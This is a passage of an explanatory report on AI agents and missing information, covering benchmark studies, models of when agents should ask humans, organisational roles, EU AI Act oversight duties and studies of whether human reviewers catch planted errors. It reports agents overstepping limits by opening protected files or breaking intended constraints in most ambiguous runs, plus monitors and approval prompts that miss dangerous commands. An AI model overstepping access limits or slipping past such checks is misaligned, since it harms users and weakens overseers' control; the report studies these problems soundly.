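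When agents didn't ask, their behavior depended on what was unclear. Huang and colleagues give the most detail for GLM-5.3 running in Codex. It used tools meant for a different goal in 72.8% of runs with an ambiguous goal, and consulted misleading sources in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context. Across all the systems, ambiguous context also raised the average text processed from about 107,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 181,000, probably because agents kept searching and comparing sources.

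When the goal was missing, GLM-5.3 in Codex kept to the constraints but stopped before the final action in 112 of 141 runs. It asked for clarification in 55 of these and stopped without asking in the other 57. Deployers therefore can't assume that an agent that stops has asked for help.

The worst-looking result, the one for missing constraints, is weak evidence about the agents' judgement. The complete version of the scheduling task forbids the agent to open protected profiles. The version with missing constraints removes the ban and instructs the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". It also removes the warning from the description of the tool that exports protected credentials. A human assistant with these instructions would probably have opened the same files. The 0% success rate shows that agents don't follow rules they haven't been given, which is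 a good reason to write the rules down.

The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because it gives the agent a reason to hesitate. The agent must not retrieve clearly secret material and must decide whether it needs the profile. Across all tasks, agents asked in only 5.8% of these runs and broke the intended constraints in 53.4%.

### What answers would have changed

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent had asked a question and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% for tasks with missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for tasks with missing constraints.

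Most of that difference comes from how often the agents asked. When constraints were missing, agents asked in 4.9% of runs. A full answer would have led to success in about 65% of those, or about 3.2% of all runs.

These estimates assume that the person supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known it from the start. They also don't account for constraints the agent broke before asking. For example, an agent that opens the customer's private file and then asks whether it was allowed to would count as a success if it usually succeeds with complete instructions.

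On the other hand, the experiment may have discouraged questions. Codex, for example, ran in a non-interactive mode, in which an agent has little reason to expect a reply. The request rates may therefore be lower than they would be with a person at the keyboard. (How often deployed agents ask their users is a matter for usage data.)

### Is asking a trait of the model?

The two benchmarks differ in ways that affect what they can show:

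| | HiL-Bench | AM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete instructions | Three to five gaps per task | Mainly one kind of gap per version |
| Succeeding by guessing | Almost impossible | Sometimes possible |
| When the agent asks | It gets the right answer, if the question is precise enough | It gets no reply |
| Harnesses | One | Four |

AM-Bench and HiL-Bench both provide evidence that the ability to do a task is separate from the ability to handle missing information. Of the five models in AM-Bench, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates when instructions were complete and the lowest when they were not. But nobody answered questions in AM-Bench, so an agent could succeed only by finding or guessing the missing information. Only HiL-Bench measures whether asking helps an agent finish.

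Trinh and colleagues attribute poor help-seeking to the models, because each model failed in much the same way in both fields. But they used only one harness (the software around the model), so they could not tell how much of the behaviour came from it. In AM-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs with incomplete instructions in the NullClaw harness, and in 3.0% in the OpenClaw harness.

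On average, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. Among those three, request rates varied more between models than between harnesses. Still, changing the harness may change how often an agent asks, even with the same model, so deployers need to test the model and harness together.

Since agents seldom ask about limits, Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may access and do, then the result they want, then which inputs to use. They did not test this advice, but it follows fairly directly from the table. The refund shop should start by writing down who may receive money and whose order the agent may change.

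### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, treats a misunderstood request as a safety risk. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the rules of an earlier version, which included a guideline to state assumptions and ask when appropriate.

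OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. Taken together, these passages mean that whether an agent should ask depends on the consequences of a wrong assumption. The refund agent may choose the wording of its reply to the nephew without asking, but it should ask before sending $60 to anybody.

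Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, in its hotel receipt example, puts more weight on who has the information. The agent looks up facts and leaves preference and intent to the user. Under both approaches, the agent would ask about the lamp. They could differ over a minor preference, such as whether the aunt's name should appear on the parcel, which the agent can't look up but could probably guess without much harm.

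Written guidance doesn't guarantee that an agent will ask when it should. When constraints were ambiguous in AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol asked in about 4% of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in about 0.5%, averaged over the four harnesses. These rates don't prove that the models ignored OpenAI's guidance, because an agent could also follow it by leaving a doubtful file alone. But the phrase "as appropriate" leaves the hardest part to the model, which must judge how likely its assumption is to be wrong and how much a question would burden the person answering it.

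### Search again or ask?

Even an agent that knows what it is missing has to decide whether to ask or keep searching. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse this choice mathematically for agents that share one person. In each period, an agent can search the records for the missing information or do other work on its task. It can also send the person a question and carry on while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

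Suppose the refund agent is looking through old tickets for an earlier decision about a late, damaged gift. Let p be the chance that the tickets contain one, and a the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. (In the escalation formula, p meant something else, the chance that the agent is right.) After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pa(1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − a)^k)

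The numerator is the chance that the decision is in the tickets, that k searches missed it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance of k failures in a row, either because the decision isn't there or because every search missed it. With p = 0.6 and a = 0.5, q falls from 0.30 before the first search to 0.21 after one failure and 0.14 after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the decision isn't in the tickets.

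After sending its question, the agent should keep searching while the person is away if the expected saving exceeds the cost of a search. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a search costs 0.1, the person's time to answer costs 1 and each period of delay costs 1. The person is available in half of the periods, so the agent expects to wait two more. A successful search therefore saves 1 + 2 = 3, and another search is worthwhile as long as q, the chance that it succeeds, is above 0.1/3, or about 3%. This holds until the fifth failure, after which q is about 2%.

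When the agent should first ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. In the same example, an agent with no other work should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

One might expect an agent with plenty of other work to put off its question, since it can stay busy without an answer. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. Suppose that one search is enough to show whether the information is in the records, that the chance of this is 50%, and that an interruption costs 1. The other costs are as before. The expected costs are then:

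| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first, because it would otherwise spend the time waiting. An agent with other work has to put that work off to search. If it asks first and the person is available, it can work while the person answers, and the work and the answer are both finished after one period. With these numbers, asking first raises the person's chance of having to answer from 50% to 75%.

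The saving is only 0.05, or a little over 1%, so this example wouldn't justify redesigning an agent. But it shows that an agent that asks few questions isn't always well designed. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, one more unit of other work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

### Several agents and one person

A shop that runs several agents also has to decide which agent's question the owner should answer first. Each agent could score its own question by urgency and by how likely the agent is to find the answer itself, and the owner could answer the question with the highest score first. Wang and colleagues show with a small example that no such score always gives the best order.

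In the example, the person is always available, and a single search shows whether the answer is in the records. Agent A's task is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, but A has a 75% chance of finding its own answer. Agent B has a delay cost of 1 per period and a 10% chance of finding its own answer. With only these two agents, the total expected cost is 6.10 if the person answers A first and 6.135 if she answers B first, so she should start with A.

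Adding an agent C, which loses 0.5 per period of delay and has no chance of finding an answer alone, changes the best order even though A and B stay the same. The loss is now 7.65 if the person answers A first and 7.36 if she answers B first. Starting with B is better because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving only C, whereas if she starts with A, B's search will probably fail and both B and C will still need her. A score calculated for each agent separately can't reflect this change in the best order.

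The exact solution takes too long to compute when there are many agents, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation that calculates how much each pair of agents loses by sharing the person. If she is available half the time and two agents can do nothing without her, the one she answers second waits an extra two periods on average. If each period of delay on the less urgent task counts as a loss of 1, the loss from sharing is 2.

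On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, the method's average cost was 0.07% above the best possible. Its cost was on average 18.2% lower than that of always asking the most urgent question, 28.7% lower than that of searching once before asking, and 30.6% lower than that of asking in random order.

Most of this advantage comes from deciding sensibly when to search, and little from coordinating the agents. A policy that planned each task separately, as though each agent had its own person, had a cost only 1.24% above the lowest possible. Coordination matters more as the number of agents grows. In simulations with 48 tasks, the pairwise method's cost was 12.1% lower than that of separate planning. A business with three agents could probably manage without coordinating them.

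Wang and colleagues also tried the method with AI agents that had to choose a supplier without knowing the latest acceptable delivery time. The agents recognised all 91 searches that found the answer and were not misled by any of the 276 sets of documents that lacked it. When searching was expensive and the person was rarely available, the method cost 11.2% less on average than separate planning, though results varied widely across the ten cases. It saved nothing when searching was expensive but the person was always available.

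The mathematical model assumes that the person's answers and everything the agent finds are correct. In the shop, an old ticket may record a decision the owner now regrets, and a support worker in a hurry may give the wrong answer. Errors by the person would make asking less attractive, as a lower r did in the escalation formula, and errors in the records would make searching less attractive.

The agents in the model also never act on a guess, and they always know what information they are missing. HiL-Bench suggests that the second assumption is the less realistic one, since even Opus 4.6 missed about four in ten of the gaps in the database tasks and nearly two thirds of those in the programming tasks. If the refund agent doesn't notice that the policy doesn't cover the lamp, it won't send a question, and the nephew's case won't appear in the owner's queue, however well the shop has arranged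 it.

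## Who does these jobs in an organisation?

In a small shop, the owner can decide what to do about the cracked lamp, write a test for similar cases and answer the nephew's complaint herself. A larger company divides this work among people who may never meet. The engineer who tests the agent may not know that customers are angry. The support worker hears from those customers every day but may have no power to change the policy.

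### Six jobs

| Job | In the refund shop | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the goal | Deciding how much money goodwill is worth | The agent's builders choose a goal that is easy to measure |
| Writing tests | Turning old requests into test cases | The shop learns about failures from complaints |
| Setting limits | Choosing the $200 approval limit | The agent can do anything its software allows |
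| Taking exceptions | Deciding about the lamp | The nephew waits in a queue that nobody reads |
| Turning repeated exceptions into rules | Writing a policy on damaged gifts | Staff answer the same question every week, perhaps differently |
| Answering for the result | Explaining a mistake to the aunt and paying for it | Everyone involved can blame somebody else, or the agent |

Few systematic studies record who holds each job, so much of the evidence comes from companies' own accounts. The Stack, a technology news site, asked nine executives how their companies use agents for work other than software development. All nine companies sell technology to businesses, and the executives had little reason to say much about their companies' failures.

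Several companies treat an agent's goal as a business decision. Pure Storage built an agent that gives its customer-facing teams information about competitors, and decided that speed mattered more than absolute precision. An engineer who tested that agent only for accuracy would have missed the company's higher priority. Asana's chief information officer says most pilots fail because companies drop agents into workflows that lack clear owners and success metrics.

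Tests usually need people who know the work. In the deployments Pan and colleagues studied, experts in the field wrote or reviewed the answers in the test sets. At Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, support workers and administrators regularly review the agent's replies and adjust the agent.

The seller and the deployer may share the job of setting limits. Zendesk builds a control for how confident the agent must be before it acts, and each customer chooses the setting. SAP, another software company, lets agents prepare actions but leaves existing systems to carry them out. It doesn't release an agent that it can't observe, audit or roll back.

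Exceptions tend to go to whoever did the work before the agent was deployed. In Asana's IT support, agents receive and sort routine requests and flag risks as a case develops, but staff remain accountable for the outcome. It is less clear who turns exceptions into rules. F5, a networking and security company, gives a similar job to a central team that looks for methods other teams can reuse.

For the last job, Warp, which makes tools for programmers, has the simplest rule. Whoever writes the prompt is responsible for the result and may not blame the AI for poor work. GitLab's *Working with agents*, a playbook for software teams, similarly advises keeping a named person answerable however much the agent does. It also warns that unless someone deliberately divides the work between people and agents, the division will drift, because people under time pressure stop doing reviews that the workflow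 doesn't require. This is advice rather than a measured result, but it is plausible. For example, if the refund shop's weekly sample of closed conversations is optional, staff will probably skip it when they are busy in December.

### When one person holds several jobs

Under Warp's rule, one person does nearly all of the six jobs. This can work well when that person sees every result and can tell whether it is right. It would work badly for the refund agent, because the person who wrote its instructions may see only a few dozen of its ten thousand conversations.

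Some combinations also create a conflict of interest. OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when it is short of staff, according to Wang and colleagues. This is consistent with the escalation formula, since a review costs more when the team is busy. But suppose the shop's support manager sets the threshold and has to keep the queue short, while wrong refunds come out of the finance department's budget. In December, when a review costs $20 including the delay to the customer, she lowers the threshold to 80%. The agent now keeps a case in which it has an 85% chance of being right and an error would cost $200. This costs the shop $30 on average, compared with $26 if the case went to a person who is right 97% of the time. The manager has shortened her queue at the shop's expense.

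An engineer who both improves the agent and grades it has a similar conflict, because she can raise its score by loosening a criterion. The shop could let her propose tests and have someone in customer service approve them.

Separating every job would also be a mistake. Support workers who handle exceptions are the first to notice that many exceptions involve gifts. If they can't change the policy, or at least propose a change to somebody who must reply, they have to keep deciding these cases one at a time.

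### A central team or each department?

Teradata, which sells data platforms, favours central control. Its chief data and AI officer told The Stack that agents built in separate departments, or on poorly governed data, delivered far less value than those built on a shared company platform. Central control also has drawbacks, and Teradata paused several projects, some because governance used up the efficiency gains. The company gives no figures, and its preference for a shared platform matches what it sells.

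F5 combines the two approaches. It ties agents to the company's identity and access systems. Its central team supplies shared tools, while individuals and teams experiment within set limits.

Departments may start building agents and software whether or not the company plans for it. At Anthropic, non-technical employees' coding sessions with agents rose from two per month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. One sales representative spent three or four hours building a dashboard and a deal-tracking system. A central team would probably have taken longer to understand what she wanted, but she may not know who will maintain the dashboard if she leaves.

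None of these accounts compares similar companies with different arrangements, so they can't show which arrangement is better. Hayek's argument about local knowledge suggests that departments should set goals and handle exceptions, because they know the customers. It makes more sense for a central team to manage access rights, keep records of what agents did and maintain the means to switch agents off. A mistake in one department's access rights can expose every other department's data, and each department would otherwise have to build the same protections.

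### Common problems at the bottom, rare ones at the top

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), by the economist Luis Garicano, explains why organisations pass unusual cases upwards. In his model, workers need time and knowledge to produce. Each worker meets problems, some much more common than others, and produces only if somebody solves them. Learning to solve another type of problem has a cost for each person who learns it.

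Every worker benefits from learning the solutions to common problems, because she will use them often. If every worker also learned the rare ones, most of that learning would go unused, so the firm does better to have a few specialists learn them and take the problems that workers cannot solve. Specialists can pass the hardest problems to a still smaller group above them. Garicano assumes that a worker cannot tell in advance who knows the answer, so she asks the next layer up, which either solves the problem or passes it on.

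Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and can solve a share *F* of them. Each question takes *h* hours of a specialist's time, whether or not the specialist knows the answer. One specialist can then serve this many workers:

n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

If workers solve 90% of their problems and each question takes 12 minutes (0.2 hours), one specialist can serve 1 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 50 workers. If workers learn to solve 95%, she can serve 100.

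In Garicano's model, workers learn more and ask less when learning gets easier, and do the reverse when communication gets easier, because the firm can then make wider use of its specialists. An AI agent may make both easier. The shop can write a rule once and apply it in every conversation, which makes it very easy to add knowledge at the bottom of the hierarchy. The agent can also attach a summary and the relevant records to each exception, which makes asking easier. We therefore can't tell from Garicano's model alone whether a company with agents should escalate more cases or fewer.

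The model also leaves out two difficulties that agents create. First, agents often miss gaps in their instructions, whereas Garicano's workers know when they are stuck. Second, Garicano's workers refer a problem to someone above them because they lack knowledge, but an agent may have to do so because it lacks authority. The refund agent must refer a $300 refund even if it can work out the right decision, because it isn't authorised to pay it.

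### How many people does the shop need?

Suppose the shop grows to 10,000 cases a month. The hours that people spend on exceptions depend on how many cases the agent leaves to them and how long each one takes:

| | Agent resolves 92% | Agent resolves 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions per month | 800 | 400 |
| Minutes per exception | 15 | 30 |
| Hours of human work | 200 | 200 |

In the second column, the agent leaves half as many exceptions, but people work the same number of hours. A manager who cut the team in half because the agent's failure rate had halved would leave 100 hours of work undone every month.

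But the doubling from 15 to 30 minutes is a strong assumption. The agent will presumably learn to resolve the easier exceptions first. If half of the original 800 exceptions took 5 minutes each and the other half took 25, removing the easy ones would raise the average to 25 minutes and reduce the total to about 167 hours. For the total to stay at 200 hours, the hard cases must also take longer than before. This could happen if people lose practice or have to reconstruct the many steps the agent took before it got stuck.

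The kind of support staff the shop needs may change more than the number. Staff who once spent part of the day on simple questions now get only disputes, suspected fraud and cases the policy doesn't cover. The shop may also need another layer of staff between them and the owner. If support staff can settle 90% of the 800 exceptions, the other 80 go to the owner and take her 40 hours a month, at half an hour each.

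Turning repeated exceptions into rules can save much of this time. If 200 of the 800 exceptions concern damaged gifts and take 15 minutes each, a clear policy that the agent can apply saves 50 hours a month. The owner could spend two days writing the policy and recover the time within weeks, but if her only job is to clear the queue, she may never have time to write it.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, argue that adding reviewers can't solve the problem at a large scale. They rely on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety, under which a controller must have at least as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance to control. A few people can't match everything a large fleet of agents might do, so they need tools that multiply their effect, such as software that groups similar cases or stops a whole class of actions at once.

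That argument supports giving people better tools, but a company can't use it to work out how many people it needs, because there is no agreed way to count the variety of an agent's behaviour. Telukunta and colleagues also scored 35 publicly described deployments and placed all of them in the lowest band of their own maturity scale. Companies may be that unprepared, but public descriptions may also omit much of what they do. Because every deployment falls in the same band, the scores can't be used to compare how well different arrangements work.

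### What Anthropic's engineers keep for themselves

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking, and others to mean light checking.

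The engineers tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring. They kept high-level design and decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. In terms of the six jobs, they gave Claude much of the work but still set the goal, checked the work and took responsibility for the result. They also said that what they delegated changed as models improved.

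Some of the checking required expertise. One security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented but inexperienced engineer might suggest. A reviewer without much experience could have approved it.

The engineers also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as building small tools or documenting code, would not otherwise have been done. In the staffing example, new work like this would raise the number of cases above 10,000, which can add exceptions even as the agent gets better.

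These are self-reports from enthusiastic users at the company that makes the product, and the best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A successor study from October 2026, by Nathan Wilmers, Regina Catipon and two Anthropic economists, covers more departments and later models. Financial Express reports that it draws on internal company data, surveys and 17 interviews.

The later study shows the shortage of human attention much more clearly. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August 2026, agents directed by individual employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and that the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. One engineer described facing "an army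 of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

Wang and colleagues note that employees now manage competing requests from their agents and have built their own tools to decide which can wait.

The 80% figure shows that people limit how fast these agents can work, but not that the company would gain by hiring more people to answer them. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, and agents can be left waiting even when nobody is overloaded, as when an engineer opens six sessions and goes to lunch.

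Anthropic's employees also coordinate more with one another. Engineers described becoming managers of agents, and median time in meetings rose by 20%, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Managers doubled the number of code changes they submitted themselves, according to Business Today, so the roles of engineer and manager now overlap more.

Junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires after early 2025, NDTV reports, although technical hiring as a whole kept growing. This may eventually affect who can handle exceptions. GitLab warns that agents are taking over the coding work through which junior engineers learned to become senior ones. In Garicano's model, a firm can pay for its specialists' knowledge directly, but in a real company people may need to handle hundreds of common cases before they can learn to handle rare ones.

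Wilmers and colleagues caution that other employers can't copy many of Anthropic's practices. Its engineers can usually run a program to see whether it works, but a support team has no such test when it deals with a disappointed nephew.

### Does it matter if a company calls the agent an employee?

Some companies describe their agents as colleagues and give them a place in the hierarchy. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. The paper's example is an invented accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to orders and schedules routine payments, but a human manager must sign off before any money leaves the company.

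Wiles works at Boston University and her three co-authors at a research institute of the consulting firm BCG. To test whether the label matters, they gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. Finance managers received budgets and HR managers received job descriptions. They randomly told each manager that the documents came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The documents were otherwise the same. The final analysis covers 813 managers.

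The researchers scored each review with the same combination of precision and recall that HiL-Bench uses to score an agent's questions. Managers could also ask for a second reviewer. Asking earned them a reward if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and a penalty if they had caught most of them. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and others.

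Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. It did make a difference among managers whose organisations already had agents on a chart. The "AI employee" column here adds the estimated effects to the averages for the AI tool:

| Managers with agents on the chart | AI tool | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score (from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
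| Errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a second reviewer | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

Checking did not decline in the same way for the human employee's drafts, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the decline. Wiles and colleagues think managers shift responsibility to the AI even though nobody can discipline it or hold it liable. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

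Laziness does not fully explain the increase in requests for a second reviewer. A manager who has found 30% of the errors ought to ask for help, and the payments rewarded this. In this group, the "AI employee" label made managers' requests match their performance more often. But the company then pays two people to check a document that one of them could have read more carefully. In the comparison group, 98% asked for a second opinion when asking was free, and 45% did when it could cost them money. A deployer that lets staff pass cases up for free should expect a long queue of cases for senior staff.

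The researchers could randomise the label but not which companies put agents on their charts, so managers in those companies may differ in other ways. However, the researchers found no similar pattern when they grouped managers by AI use, industry or company size. The affected group is also small. If 23% of the final sample had agents on the chart, the group was about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. The evidence is weaker for responsibility than for checking, because the difference in responsibility between the two kinds of company was significant only at the 10% level.

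The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Someone might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than a colleague of six months, whether that colleague is a human or an AI. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its estimates may change.

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a human owner, setting minimum standards for important reviews and making sure that a second review doesn't replace a careful first one. They did not test these measures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls management structures designed for people a reasonable starting point, but says they are based on human constraints that agents may not share.

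### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act assigns some of these jobs, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk class includes systems for eight listed areas of use and safety components of certain regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while the shop's refund agent almost certainly would not.

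Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, and Article 26 concerns the deployer:

| Who | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Provider (Article 14) | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it |
| Deployer (Article 26) | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; follow the provider's instructions; monitor the system; keep the logs it controls for at least six months; tell workers before using the system in their workplace |

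Article 14 also requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU has delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and until 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Telukunta and colleagues give the old date of August 2026.

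The word "authority" in Article 26 may matter most for agents. A company that asks a junior employee to watch an agent but doesn't let her stop it has not assigned oversight as the Act requires. Even a well-placed overseer depends on what the provider has told her employer about the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gap between providers and deployers, and that the Act's approach to oversight is rather poorly suited to systems that work largely on their own.

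California took a narrower approach in September 2026, when it banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Such a ban gives a person formal authority over the decision, but she has little real authority if she sees only the AI's recommendation.

Singapore's IMDA framework for agentic AI covers a much wider range of agents, but it is voluntary guidance. It recommends that organisations make people meaningfully accountable and divide responsibility among senior decision-makers, the teams that build and run the agent, security staff and users. It also recommends deciding in advance when a person must approve an action, particularly one that is costly or hard to reverse. A shop that followed it would have to name someone for each of the six jobs, including deciding what happens to late, damaged gifts.

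## Do people catch the errors put before them?

The shop can have a supervisor approve every refund above $200 and still lose money if she approves the wrong ones. The value of her reviews depends on how often she is right. READY simply assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but other researchers have shown people planted errors and counted how many they noticed.

### One dangerous command

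Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask most users to approve its actions one at a time. In August 2026 Anthropic began moving many subscribers to auto mode, in which an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers.

A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. At some point in each session, one approval prompt showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor noted whether the tester let it through. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same commands. The published counts give this breakdown:

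| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. Together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers would have caught about 16 of those at their overall rate. Six is a small number, but the result suggests that a deployer shouldn't rely on people to catch what an automated check misses.

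Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts and so make up more of the later results. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can explain only a small part of their failures.

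People may catch more errors when doing their own work. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and any who assumed the test environment was harmless were right, because the dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also had a product change to defend. Its article doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

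In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the check, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, so the experiment's result probably isn't just due to the test environment. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

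### Do people judge plans better than commands?

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests and 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This may mean that people judge an agent's aims better than its individual actions. The shop owner, for example, knows what she wants for her customers but may not understand a database command.

Neither figure shows how many errors people catch. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 30 of the requests are bad. A user who refuses exactly those 30 and a user who refuses 30 at random both have a rejection rate of 3%, but the second user catches only about one of the bad requests.

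A user may also reject a plan that contains no error. She may have changed her mind, or the plan may have reminded her of something she forgot to mention. Reviewing the plan is then a good use of her time, just as reading outputs helped practitioners work out their criteria, but her rejection doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous step.

Plans are also easier to read than commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that in 31 of them, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

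General carelessness doesn't explain the difference. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, so knowing about the risk doesn't seem to be enough to make people look closely. The survey relies on self-reports, and it compares how developers review actions with how they review code, not plans.

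*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) ran a more direct test in the last of its three user studies, using an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. People may well engage more with aims than with commands, but there is little evidence yet that they judge aims better. An experimenter could test this by planting bad plans as well as bad commands.

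### Wrong advice to doctors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias. People overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on wrong advice. Medical researchers have measured the second form by giving doctors deliberately bad advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

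| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of these mammograms. A product that made this many errors would probably not stay in use for long, so the percentages may not apply in hospitals.

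Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% in the other group.

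Those averages cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, accuracy on those was about 23 percentage points lower. But the other group had correct advice on the same cases, so some of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than believing bad advice. A third group without any AI would have separated these two effects.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) avoids this difficulty because its medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample before seeing the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, the experts then moved to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. Of these changes, 29 were right and 38 were wrong, so bad advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. The experts followed more than 7% of the wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. Under time pressure, they didn't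 give in more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

### How far do these results apply to people at work?

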